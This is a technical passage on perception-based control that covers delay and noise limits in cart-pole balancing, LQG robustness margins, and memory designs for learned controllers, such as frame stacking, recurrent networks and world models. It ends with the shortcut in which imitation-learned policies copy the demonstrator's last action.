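$$\max_\omega |T| \;\ge\; e^{\lambda\tau}\left|\frac{\lambda+\mu}{\lambda-\mu}\right|,$$

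without the second factor if there is no unstable zero. The first factor is the amount by which a small lean grows before the controller can react to it. With a delay of 100 ms it is 1.4 for a 1 m pole and 1.9 for a 0.25 m pole, which falls twice as fast. The most accurate flow network in Boyle and colleagues' comparison took 120 ms per estimate, which alone would put the bound at 1.5 for the longer pole. These lengths assume that all the mass is at the tip. A uniform stick behaves like one of two-thirds its length, so the "1 m pole" corresponds to a uniform stick of 1.5 m.

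Because the two factors multiply, delay does more harm when visibility is poor. Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay. With that delay and a heavy cart, their formula gives a bound of 3.8 for a 0.5 m stick watched at its tip, and 15 for a 1 m stick watched at its midpoint. Readers can check the comparison with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks their view of the tip, since peripheral vision would otherwise supply the missing information.

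A better-designed controller can move the amplification to other frequencies but can't remove it. Leong and Doyle show that a weighted average of $\ln|T|$ over all frequencies must be at least the logarithm of the bound, so a controller that suppresses noise at some frequencies amplifies it more at others. They call this the waterbed effect and use it to explain why a stick that is hard to balance swings more widely.

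The exponential bound applies even when the designer knows the delay exactly and the controller predicts ahead to compensate. Control is harder still when the delay is unknown, because no fixed linear controller can stabilize the pole for every delay from zero up to $2/\lambda$, which is 0.64 seconds for the 1 m pole and 0.32 seconds for the 0.25 m pole.

### A test with learned controllers

These bounds hold for any controller, so they should apply to learned ones too. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, using a simulated cart-pole with a 1 m pole. The camera faced the cart head-on, so the cart moved towards and away from it. Xu and colleagues hid the top of the pole and trained a network on 40,000 labelled images to estimate the distance of the highest point still visible. They trained a separate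 network for each height of that point and for each type of image, either ordinary colour (RGB) or depth, in which each pixel records a distance.

A policy then received the last 200 distance estimates, covering 4 seconds, and chose the push. It was trained by reinforcement learning for up to 10,000 attempts with Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. For comparison, Xu and colleagues fitted a linear model to recorded data and used it to design a classical $H_\infty$ controller, which limits the worst-case amplification. A trial succeeded if the pole stayed within 15 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.6 m of the centre for 10 seconds. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with the bound for a heavy cart. With the actual masses, 1 kg for the cart and 0.1 kg for the pole, the last three bounds are slightly higher, at 2.1, 2.9 and 3.9.

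| Highest visible point | Bound on peak of $T$ | Learned policy: exact distance / depth / RGB | $H_\infty$ controller: exact distance / depth / RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 | 100% / 100% / 58% | 76% / 66% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 2.0 | 100% / 99% / 1% | 57% / 41% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 2.7 | 100% / 69% / 0% | 26% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 3.6 | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

(The paper's running text attributes the 31% to depth images, but its table of results lists it under RGB.)

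The typical error of the RGB networks was only 0.25% of the range of distances, compared with 0.03% for depth images. The cart and pole could move the visible point through about 1.7 m, so the RGB error was roughly 4 mm. By the two-frame formula, independent errors of that size at 50 frames per second produce a velocity error of 0.3 m/s, six times the highest speed at which the cart started. The policy could reduce this error by averaging over its long history, but not by enough. Hiding the top 10 cm of the pole cut the success rate with RGB from 58% to 1%, while the success rate with exact distances did not fall. Average survival time with RGB fell less sharply, from 8.4 to 5.0 seconds. These results fit the bound, which implies that the same noise does more damage as the visible point moves down.

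Amplified sensor noise cannot explain the failures at 0.7 m with exact distances, which contain no noise. Xu and colleagues conjecture that in the harder settings only nearly optimal policies earn useful rewards, which leaves little feedback to learn from. Another of their results also supports learning as the obstacle. When they fitted the model to the full state, including the speeds, and ran the resulting $H_\infty$ controller on RGB estimates at 0.7 m, it recovered from a lean of 6.3 degrees at rest. In the main test, the starting lean never exceeded 2.9 degrees. Control from those images was therefore possible, at least from rest, even though neither method learned it from the distance measurements.

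Part of the difficulty also came from reducing each image to one number. If the network had estimated the distance of the cart as well, the controller could have calculated the lean from the difference, and there would have been no unstable zero. Designers can often avoid such a limit by having the perception network measure a second point. The policy also did not receive its own past pushes, which would have helped it separate the effects of its actions from the motion already under way.

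The experiment covers one task in simulation and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so another algorithm or longer training might move the point at which learning fails. The bound comes from a linear model that holds only for small angles. It limits noise amplification and doesn't predict success rates, which at a bound of 2.0 were 1% for one kind of controller and 31% for another. The $H_\infty$ controllers tended to balance the pole perfectly from small starting angles and fail almost at once from larger ones. They reached their final performance with fewer than 20,000 data points, while the policies needed more than 500,000.

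Later theory supports the link between hard control and hard learning, though mostly for linear systems. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves that for some systems, even stable ones, a common family of reinforcement learning methods needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and it extends the approach to partially observed systems. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives a lower bound on the data any algorithm needs to learn a good controller from recordings of a partially observed linear system. The bound still holds if the algorithm is given a stack of past observations. However, *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a method that needs an amount of data that depends on the number of unstable motions, not the size of the full state, and a cart-pole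 has only one motion that grows exponentially. In *From Pixels to Torques with Linear Feedback* (2024), a linear policy that works directly on pixels balances a real cart-pole after learning from a small amount of data, so camera input alone does not make the task hard.

### Treating the estimate as the truth

A common way to build a controller is to design it as if it received the exact state, and then give it the estimate instead. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It is justified under conditions that Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, illustrate with a linear machine $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ and measurements $y_t=Cx_t+\eta_t$, where $\eta_t$ is noise. The estimator predicts and corrects as a Kalman filter does, with a fixed matrix of gains $L$. The controller applies $u_t=K\hat x_t$. With $e_t=\hat x_t-x_t$ for the estimation error,

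$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{t+1}\\ e_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A+BK&BK\\0&A-LC\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_t\\ e_t\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\L\end{pmatrix}\eta_t.$$

The zero in the lower left means that the estimation error evolves independently of what the machine is doing. The whole loop is therefore stable if the controller would stabilize the machine given the exact state and the estimation error decays to zero. If the noise is also Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, a Kalman filter combined with the best controller for the exact state is optimal. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

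The lower-left entry is no longer zero when the model is wrong. If the motor is $m$ times as strong as the estimator assumes, the entry becomes $(1-m)BK$, and the machine's motion feeds into the estimation error. A camera error that depends on the state has the same effect, because an error of $Jx$ in the measurement puts $LJ$ in that entry. The controller and the estimator can then each be stable alone but unstable together.

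Given the exact state, the optimal controller for a quadratic cost has a guaranteed safety margin. With a single motor, the system stays stable if the motor is at least half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margin is guaranteed once a Kalman filter supplies the state.

His counterexample has two state variables, one motor and one sensor:

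$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v,$$

where $w$ is a disturbance and $v$ is sensor noise. Let $a$ be the weight of state errors in the cost relative to motor effort, and $b$ the strength of the disturbance relative to the sensor noise. The optimal control gains are both $f=2+\sqrt{4+a}$ and the optimal filter gains are both $h=2+\sqrt{4+b}$. If the real motor is $m$ times as strong as the filter assumes, stability requires

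$$m<1+\frac{1}{fh}.$$

With $a=b=1$, a motor 5.6% too strong destabilises the loop, and with $a=b=1000$, an excess of only 0.09% does so. Since $f$ and $h$ are never below 4, the loop in this example cannot tolerate an excess of more than 6.25%, whatever the weights. The margin shrinks as the designer makes both the controller and the filter more aggressive, even though each is optimal for the stated cost and noise.

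The estimator with the smallest expected error is therefore not always the safest one to control with. This matters for learned estimators because training usually minimises average squared error on recorded data, without accounting for changes in the motor or the delay. Doyle suggested designing the filter for extra, fictitious disturbances, which makes it somewhat less accurate but more robust. In many systems this restores most of the lost margin, but it cannot fully restore it in systems with an unstable zero, as with the partly hidden pole. He also wrote that LQG designers have to check the margins of each design individually. An engineer can check a learned controller's margins by multiplying its commands by factors such as 0.8 and 1.2, and by adding delay, until it fails.

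### Errors that grow away from the training data

A learned perception network is most accurate on images like those it was trained on, so its error usually depends on where the machine is. A small error can take the machine somewhere less familiar, where the error is larger. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) derives conditions under which this cycle stops. The paper assumes known linear dynamics and a learned map from each image to part of the state, such as position. The controller gets velocity from the history of these position estimates.

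Let $R$ be the largest error on the training images, and suppose the error grows by at most $S$ for each unit of distance from the nearest training point. Let $\rho_0$ be how far the machine would stray from the training data with perfect perception, and $\Phi$ the most by which the closed loop can amplify perception errors into deviations of the state. The largest error $\varepsilon$ and the largest distance $\rho$ then satisfy

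$$\varepsilon\le R+S\rho,\qquad \rho\le\rho_0+\Phi\varepsilon,$$

and substituting the second into the first gives

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{R+S\rho_0}{1-S\Phi}\quad\text{if } S\Phi<1.$$

In an invented example, the training error is 1 cm, the error grows by 5 cm for each metre of distance from the training data, and the planned route stays within 20 cm of that data. With $\Phi=4$, the error stays below 2.5 cm and the machine stays within 30 cm of familiar positions. With $\Phi=16$, the error may reach 10 cm and the machine may be 1.8 m from familiar positions. At $\Phi=20$ there is no bound. The growth rate $S$ must also remain valid as far from the training data as the machine may go, which adds a stricter condition on $\Phi$.

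Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems in which violating this condition can cause instability, although worst-case conditions like it are often too cautious. Their example is a mass pushed along a line, with an error that grows just fast enough to make $S\Phi=1$. They also used a simulated vehicle to compare controllers designed to meet the condition with standard LQG controllers and others designed without regard to perception errors that depend on position. The CARLA driving simulator generated dashboard images, and either a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or a classical method that matches visual features estimated the vehicle's position from them. The standard controllers steered the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed, while those designed to meet the condition kept it close to that data.

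Measuring $S$ takes a lot of data. Dean and colleagues estimate it by sampling densely around every training point and taking the steepest change in error. With four state variables and a grid spacing of one-tenth of the radius covered, this takes about 10,000 samples per training point. They also warn that a new controller visits different states from the controller that collected the data, so statistical guarantees based on the old data may not hold for the new controller.

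Dean and Recht show that the average error is the wrong measure. In their example, the machine is unstable and perception is perfect over an interval except at one point, where it returns zero. The average error over the interval is zero, but a certain sequence of targets leads the machine through that point to the edge of the interval, where perception stops working and the state then grows without limit. If the error is instead below $\varepsilon$ everywhere in the region of use, and that region is large enough, acting on the estimate as if it were true increases the worst-case cost by at most $\varepsilon$ times the loop's sensitivity to measurement noise.

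Dean and Recht's bound on this extra cost falls roughly as $N^{-1/(r+4)}$, where $N$ is the number of training samples and $r$ is the number of quantities that determine the image. Halving the bound takes 64 times as much data if the image depends on two position coordinates, and 1,024 times as much if it depends on a camera's full position and orientation in space. The bound applies to a simple method that averages the labels of similar training images. A neural network may do better in practice, but without the same guarantee.

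More recent work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models a vehicle whose perception switches at random between modes, with a separate controller gain for each, and gives a sufficient condition for the mean squared state to remain bounded. *VISION-SLS* (2026) extends guarantees to nonlinear dynamics by treating the perception error as a disturbance of limited size. The controller can then choose movements that yield more information while staying within its safety constraints. The guarantee holds only while the error stays within limits calibrated beforehand, so it may no longer hold for an image unlike those used for calibration, even if the controller's calculations don't change.

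## Choosing how the controller remembers past frames

To estimate velocity from images, a controller must keep either earlier frames or a summary of them. This choice determines how far back in time the controller has information. It also affects how easily the network learns to use that information, because a network can receive two frames that determine the speed and still act as if it had received only one.

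### Frame stacking

Frame stacking keeps the last few frames in a buffer and feeds them to the network together, as if they were extra colour channels of one image. The first layer can then compare the same pixel at different times. DQN, the Atari-playing network that made the method popular, receives four images. Castro explains that, to make each one, the software repeats an action for four screen frames and takes the larger value of each pixel from the last two. At the console's 60 frames per second, the images are 67 milliseconds apart and the four span about 0.2 seconds. Taking the larger value keeps objects that a game draws only on alternate frames, but a moving object can then appear twice in one image. These were still the default settings in 2025.

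A frame stack has no internal memory to train, and a damaged frame drops out of it after a fixed number of steps. Its main weakness is that it loses anything older than its oldest frame. Also, if the software fills the empty buffer with copies of the first frame at the start of a run, a machine that is already moving appears to be at rest.

The spacing of the frames can matter more than their number. In *DynamicVLA*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026) varied which camera frames a robot policy received when grasping moving objects, using simulated cameras at 25 frames per second. The policy succeeded in 38.2% of trials with the current frame alone. Adding the previous frame raised this to 43.4%, and instead adding the frame two back, from 80 milliseconds earlier, raised it to 47.1%. Adding more frames, or going one frame further back, changed the result by less than 0.2 percentage points.

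The line-fit formula for velocity explains part of this pattern. It weights each position by its distance in time from the middle of the window, so the middle one of three evenly spaced frames has no effect on the estimated velocity. But doubling the gap between two frames halves the noise in the estimate.

### Why past actions belong in the input

Camera frames show an object's motion but not the force that caused it. A 1 kg cart pushed with 1 newton and a 10 kg cart pushed with 10 newtons both gain 0.02 m/s in 20 milliseconds, so they produce the same frames, but stopping the heavier cart in the same time takes ten times the force. A controller can tell the two carts apart if it also receives a record of the forces it applied.

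Past actions also let the controller account for commands that the motor has not yet carried out. With a delay of 50 milliseconds and 50 decisions per second, the last three commands are enough. If the camera is mounted on the robot's arm, the controller also needs its past actions or joint readings to separate the object's motion from the camera's.

A policy without randomness could in principle work out its past actions from its past observations, but training usually adds random exploration, and a safety limit may override a command during deployment. The input should therefore include the command that the motor actually received. In imitation learning, which trains a policy on recorded demonstrations, a policy that receives past actions may learn to repeat the last one instead of using the images.

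### Differences between encoded frames

A designer can also build a network that subtracts one frame from another. In *Reinforcement Learning with Latent Flow*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2021) first tested this idea without images, on five simulated control tasks. They trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on different inputs, with three runs each. Policies that received true positions and velocities learned quickly, whereas those that received only positions often failed. Policies given the current positions plus the last three differences between positions, a method called Flare, nearly matched those with true velocities on most tasks.

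Flare also did better on most tasks than a stack of the last four positions, and better than a recurrent layer that read the same four. The stack contains the same information as Flare's input, since each can be converted into the other by adding and subtracting. The network must therefore learn more easily from Flare's input.

Scale is a likely reason. Suppose a cart's position typically varies by 0.5 m and its speed by 0.5 m/s, with frames 20 milliseconds apart. Two successive positions then differ by about 1 cm. Their average gives the position and their difference gives the velocity, but when both combinations are scaled to unit length, the average varies 100 times as much as the difference. A linear layer trained by plain gradient descent learns the weights for each combination at a rate proportional to its variance, so it learns the velocity 10,000 times more slowly than the position.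 Common optimisers adjust the step size of each weight separately, which helps if the difference is a separate input, but not if the network has to compute it from the two positions using large weights that nearly cancel. Dividing the difference by the frame interval, which Flare does not do, would put velocity and position on similar scales.

For images, Flare passes each frame $o_t$ through the same encoder $E$ and subtracts the results:

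$$z_t=E(o_t),\qquad \delta_t=z_t-z_{t-1}.$$

The policy receives the recent $z$ and $\delta$ values together. Shang and colleagues compared this with RAD, a 2020 method that stacks frames and randomly shifts the training images. The table gives the average score and standard deviation after a million simulated steps, over five training runs.

| Task | Flare | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped Walk | 488 ± 221 | 322 ± 229 |
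| Pendulum Swingup | 809 ± 31 | 520 ± 321 |
| Hopper Hop | 217 ± 59 | 211 ± 27 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 661 ± 315 | 249 ± 98 |
| Walker Run | 556 ± 93 | 628 ± 39 |

Flare did worse than RAD on Walker Run and barely better on Hopper Hop. On Pendulum Swingup it was better on average and far more consistent. Two further tests support the subtraction as the cause of the gains. When Shang and colleagues encoded each frame separately but left out the differences, the method only matched RAD on Pendulum Swingup and fell well below Flare on Quadruped Walk. Flare also did best on Pendulum Swingup with only two frames, and more frames slowed learning.

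The gain does not carry over to every task. In *Temporal Shift Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Wongpiromsarn and Jannesari, 2021), Flare beat frame stacking on the Atari game Asterix, roughly equalled it on Riverraid, and did worse on Freeway and Pong. On Pong, Flare's total reward was negative, while stacking's was positive. Thomas and colleagues used their own version of Flare, so a flaw in that version could explain the poor results. They proposed instead to mix the frames inside the encoder by moving between a fifth and a third of each layer's features forward by one time step. This method needs no extra parameters and beat stacking on all four games.

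These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the designs behind them are still in use. DynamicVLA, a 2026 system, uses ordinary frame stacking, joining two time steps at the input. *Frozen in a Frame* derives its motion features from differences between encoded frames. Other image-based systems have moved to recurrent networks and world models.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network stores a summary instead of frames. At each step it updates an internal memory from the new observation and the last action,

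$$m_t=F(m_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1}),$$

and the policy acts on $m_t$. Even a single remembered number can give a rough velocity. Let the memory be a running average of the measured position $y_t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1:

$$m_t=c\,m_{t-1}+(1-c)\,y_t.$$

When the object moves, the average trails behind it. At a steady speed $v$, with time $D$ between frames, the gap settles at $cDv/(1-c)$, so the velocity estimate is

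$$\hat v=\frac{1-c}{cD}\,(y_t-m_t).$$

The earlier camera example has 30 frames per second and a position error of 7.5 mm. With $c=0.75$, the velocity estimate has noise of 0.06 m/s and a delay of 117 milliseconds. A line fitted through eight frames has the same delay and a little over half the noise. A trained network has many memory units, so it can learn better filters than this one, including filters that adapt when the motion changes.

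The influence of an old frame fades gradually. In the example it shrinks by a quarter at every step, so about 10% is left after eight steps. A network can learn to hold some information much longer, but the effect of a damaged frame may then last longer too. Training is also harder than for a stack. The network has to run through whole sequences, and these are usually cut to a fixed length, so it gets little direct training signal for remembering anything beyond that length.

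Flare's comparison was not a demanding test of recurrent policies. The recurrent layer was small, and because it read only four positions at a time, it could not use the longer memory that is the main reason to choose such a network. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2022), Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov found that, with careful choices of architecture and settings, their recurrent policies often matched or beat methods designed for particular kinds of partial observability.

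An earlier Atari experiment, *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, gave a recurrent version of DQN one frame at a time. On the normal games, it played about as well overall as the version with stacked frames, but it lost less performance when frames went missing after training. A fair comparison should therefore tune both designs and include some missing frames.

### World models with a recurrent state

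A world model also carries a memory forward, but it learns to predict what happens next. One update has two parts:

$$\bar m_t=F(m_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad m_t=G(\bar m_t,o_t).$$

The world model first predicts the new internal state from the old one and the last action. It then corrects the prediction using the new frame, much as a Kalman filter does, but the estimate stays implicit. The policy uses the corrected state, $m_t$, to choose an action. In Dreamer, a well-known family of such systems, the policy is also trained on sequences that the world model generates.

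Training the memory to predict images provides a training signal at every step, even when rewards are rare. The memory can learn to store velocity if that helps predict the next frame, even before the policy has learned to use it. If a frame is missing, the system can skip the correction it would have made from that frame and continue from its prediction.

The training objective can also be a poor match for control. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a ball four pixels wide covers about 0.4% of the area, so a model that predicts the background well and the ball badly may still have a small average error. The prediction step also depends on the conditions in the training data. If the motor weakens, the model predicts too much movement from each command, and the error grows until a frame arrives to correct it. A prediction that looks good is therefore not enough evidence that the state contains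 an accurate velocity.

### A separate estimator

In the remaining design, an estimator computes quantities such as position and speed from the images, and the policy acts on those estimates. The estimator can be a classical filter, a neural network or a combination. Its memory lasts as long as its motion model stays accurate.

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) names two advantages of keeping the estimator separate from the policy. Engineers can replace a camera or improve the estimator without changing the policy, as long as the estimator's outputs keep the same meaning. After a failure, investigators can also check whether the estimate was wrong or the policy made a bad decision with a good estimate. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide in advance which quantities matter, and the policy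 cannot recover anything the estimator discards.

Gupta and colleagues compared frame stacking with explicit beliefs in the Ant Tag task, where a simulated four-legged robot has to find and touch a moving target that it can detect only nearby. A particle filter represented the robot's belief as a set of 100 weighted guesses of the target's position. The table gives the success rates of a policy with a stack of eight observations, a policy that received only the mean and covariance of the guesses, and the best policy that received the whole set.

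| Task | Stack of 8 | Mean and covariance | Whole set of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Tag | 2% | 55% | 87% |
| Lantern Ant Tag (shorter detection range) | 0% | 32% | 59% |
| Hideout Ant Tag (target near one of two dens) | 73% | 29% | 75% |

In Ant Tag, an episode lasts up to 400 steps and the target starts out of range, so eight observations often contain no sighting. In Hideout Ant Tag, the stacking policy also received information about the possible dens, which made a long memory less important. The mean and covariance were a poor summary there because Gupta and colleagues arranged the safe and dangerous dens so that both statistics came out the same.

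The comparison gave explicit beliefs an important advantage, because the filter was given the target's motion rule. The inputs were positions and sightings rather than images, and the comparison included no recurrent policy. The results show that a short stack fails when the relevant observation is too old, but not whether an explicit estimator beats a well-tuned recurrent network.

A longer window would not have fully solved the problem. In another task, where the policy had to identify a hidden number from noisy clues, a stack that held the entire episode reached 26%, against 57% for the best explicit belief without extra training. The stack contained all the information, but the policy did not learn to combine it well.

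### Robot policies on moving objects

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. In most test tasks, objects stay still until the robot touches them, so a single frame is often enough. *TemporalFlow-VLA* (2026) notes that π0 and π0.5, two prominent models of this kind, still base their detailed movements largely on the present observation.

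In *SWEEP-Bench*, Honda, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026) measured how much this lowers success rates when objects move. They trained eight robot models on 80 simulated conveyor-belt tasks, with belt speeds from 0.10 to 0.40 m/s. One version of each model received only the current images, and the other also received images from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds earlier. Two of the models, Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM, build on video generators instead of image-and-text networks. The table gives the average success rates over 13 speeds.

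| Model | Current frame only | With two past frames | Originally trained on several input frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 46.1% | 40.5% | No |
| π0-FAST | 30.4% | 31.3% | No |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 19.4% | 13.9% | No |
| GR00T N1.7 | 21.8% | 21.3% | No |
| VLA-JEPA | 13.0% | 13.6% | No |
| Cosmos Policy | 32.1% | 41.6% | Yes |
| Fast-WAM | 9.5% | 35.9% | Yes |
| DynamicVLA | 12.0% | 51.5% | Yes |

Past frames helped only the three models whose original training had used several frames. For the other five, they made little difference or reduced success. This suggests that models often can't learn to use past frames that are added only in the final stage of training. The evidence is inconclusive because the models differ in other ways and Honda and colleagues trained each version only once.

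Six of the eight models did best at intermediate speeds, with or without past frames. Honda and colleagues labelled the failures of the versions with past frames by hand. In those versions, the six models acted before the object arrived in 48% of episodes at 0.10 m/s and after it had passed in 69% at 0.40 m/s. They behaved roughly as if every belt moved at the average speed of the demonstrations. An object with 0.3 m to travel arrives after 1.2 seconds at the average speed of 0.25 m/s but after 3 seconds at 0.10 m/s, so a gripper timed for the average would close 1.8 seconds early on the slower belt.

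A small network that compared two frames 0.1 seconds apart estimated the belt speed with an average error of 0.010 m/s, so the images did contain the speed. Honda and colleagues therefore trained four of the models, all of which received past frames, to accept the belt speed as an extra number. On 20 of the tasks, giving the models the true speed raised their success rates by 34 percentage points for π0.5, 20 for Fast-WAM, 15 for DynamicVLA and 12 for VLA-JEPA. When the network's estimate replaced the true speed, without further training, the models kept between 83% and 105% of the gain.

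On a real conveyor, π0.5 scored 31 out of 100 with past frames, 66 when it also received the estimated speed, and 80 with the true speed. Past frames alone raised its score by 3 points and Fast-WAM's by 8, but neither change was statistically significant. For a model that does not already use past frames, a separate speed estimator is worth trying before a longer history. A conveyor is a favourable case, however, because everything on it moves in the same direction at the same speed. In a scene with several moving objects, the estimator also has to pick the right one.

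Constant speed also makes the task easier. After training on accelerating belts, only Fast-WAM did better on them than at constant speed, while DynamicVLA's success fell by 11 points. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) describes a benchmark that also includes random, stop-and-go and sudden jumping motion, which would test whether a policy keeps updating its velocity estimate.

Other experiments also indicate that raw frames may not be enough. In *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026), a real robot had to recognise the motion of objects on a screen. A single-frame model did worst, and a model with eight frames did only somewhat better. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that existing models perform far worse when targets move, and combines past optical flow with predictions of the object's motion. According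 to Honda and colleagues, that paper found little benefit from raw past frames in a test on ten tasks.

Past frames also become less useful while the robot computes its response. DynamicVLA takes 0.226 seconds to produce a sequence of actions, during which an object at 0.5 m/s moves 11 cm. Xie and colleagues start the next computation as soon as the previous one ends, and discard actions whose intended time has passed. With neither measure, success fell from 47.1% to 30.3%, a larger drop than from removing the past frame.

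Honda and colleagues paused the simulation while each model computed, so their simulated results leave out the computing delay. *FoveaWAM* (2026) reports that pausing changed the ranking of 9 out of 11 methods on its own benchmark. With the delay included, motion history added 19.6 points to the success rate of its fast model but only 4.3 to π0.5's. *DSDyn-VLA* (Li, 2026) treats missing motion cues, computing delay and the lack of mid-course correction as separate problems. Li's system addresses all three and succeeded about six times as often as π0.5 on real moving objects, though that figure does not isolate the effect of the motion cues.

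### Matching the memory to the time out of view

The memory has to reach back to the last moment when the needed information was in view. If an object stays visible and only its velocity is missing, two well-spaced frames may be enough. Their spacing follows from the accuracy required. With a position error of $s$ in each frame and a tolerable velocity error of $e$, the gap should be at least

$$D=\frac{\sqrt2\,s}{e}.$$

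For $s=7.5$ mm and $e=0.1$ m/s, this is 0.106 seconds, or about three frame intervals at 30 frames per second. A much longer gap would add delay and isn't needed for accuracy.

If the object can disappear for a time $H$, the window has to include the gap as well as the frames that reveal the velocity. With $f$ frames per second and $n$ frames to measure the velocity, the number of consecutive frames is

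$$N=n+fH.$$

Suppose a small object moving at 2 m/s passes behind a post 0.6 m wide and is hidden for 0.3 seconds, or nine frames. The stack must hold those nine frames plus four earlier ones to measure the object's speed, 13 in total. Keeping every third frame reduces this to five and still leaves two views of the object, 0.1 seconds apart. DQN's four images reach back only 0.2 seconds, so just before the object reappeared, none of them would show it.

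If the same object disappears for 3 seconds, the full stack grows to 94 frames, most of which do not show it. A recurrent network or world model is a better choice in this case, and also when the length of the gap is unknown. Training sequences should contain gaps at least as long as those expected in use.

A position estimate becomes less accurate while the object is out of view, even if the controller has a longer memory. The four-frame velocity error of 0.10 m/s causes a position error of about 3.5 cm after 0.3 seconds and 31 cm after 3 seconds. An unseen acceleration of only 0.2 m/s² adds 1 cm after 0.3 seconds and 90 cm after 3 seconds. After a long gap, the controller needs a measure of how uncertain the position has become, so that it can slow down or look for the object. A separate estimator that reports its uncertainty is most useful here, if engineers can write down or learn a reasonable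 model of the object's motion.

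## Training on frame histories without learning shortcuts

Frames that reveal velocity usually also reveal what the machine's driver or operator just did. Suppose three frames, $\Delta$ seconds apart, show a cart at positions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. They give two successive velocities, and the change between these gives the average acceleration:

$$\bar a=\frac{p_2-2p_1+p_0}{\Delta^2}.$$

Three frames are enough to estimate a cart's acceleration, and multiplying that by the cart's mass gives roughly the push it received. If the actions are target positions, as on many robot arms, two frames are enough to estimate the last action. A network trained to imitate recorded demonstrations can therefore work out the demonstrator's last action and repeat it. This is usually a good guess at the next action, because demonstrators rarely change what they are doing from one frame to the next.

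### A driver who brakes on 2% of frames

Suppose a recording contains 10,000 frames at 10 frames per second, and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each time. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it matches the driver on 99.8% of frames. A policy that bases its actions on the road but gets 1% of frames wrong matches only 99%, so training favours copying. Testing on a held-out part of the recording gives the same ranking, because the last action there is still the driver's, not the policy's own.

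On the road, the last action comes from the policy instead of the driver. A policy that only copies the last action starts out not braking and therefore never brakes. One that mostly copies but responds weakly to the images brakes too late. If it has a 10% chance of starting to brake on each frame that calls for braking, it starts 9 frames (0.9 s) late on average, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 18 m in that time. In 12% of cases, it does not brake at all during the two seconds in which the driver would have braked.

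### Experiments that show copying

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. They call this causal misidentification, now usually known as causal confusion, because the policy mistakes an effect of the action for its cause.

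Experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games tested the idea by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or failed completely. On Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when they played.

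In that experiment, the policy received the previous action directly. de Haan and colleagues also cite a simulated driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that instead added the car's past positions. This history again improved predictions of held-out driving, but the policy averaged 6.5 collisions with it and 3.4 without it. The collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6, so this result is weaker evidence than the consistent pattern across the control tasks.

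Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, tested for copying more directly. They removed velocities from the observations in six simulated robot tasks and trained policies to imitate a demonstrator using the last two observations. They then trained another network to predict each policy's next action from its nine previous actions. On all six tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error for the imitator was an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Policies with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward, and some running robots never started to move.

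Even so, two observations worked better than one on five of the six tasks. Removing the history would therefore prevent copying but also deprive the policy of the velocity information it needs.

### Cars that stay stopped

A policy can take a similar shortcut without frame history if it receives the machine's measured speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network in the CARLA simulator on single images and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame. The network learned to associate zero speed with no throttle, so after stopping at a red light it sometimes did not restart. They call this the inertia problem.

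A larger share of test drives failed in this way as the amount of training data increased. Longer recordings of ordinary driving contain more waiting at lights, which strengthens the association.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the same image network to predict the car's speed as a second output. The prediction had to come from the image alone, so the network could not copy the measured speed. The table shows the percentage of successful drives without and with this extra target.

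| Traffic | Training town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 → 97 | 66 → 90 |
| Regular | 72 → 83 | 54 → 56 |
| Dense | 28 → 42 | 13 → 24 |

The remedy reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it. Codevilla and colleagues also found that the random seed used in training could change success rates in traffic by up to 42%, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

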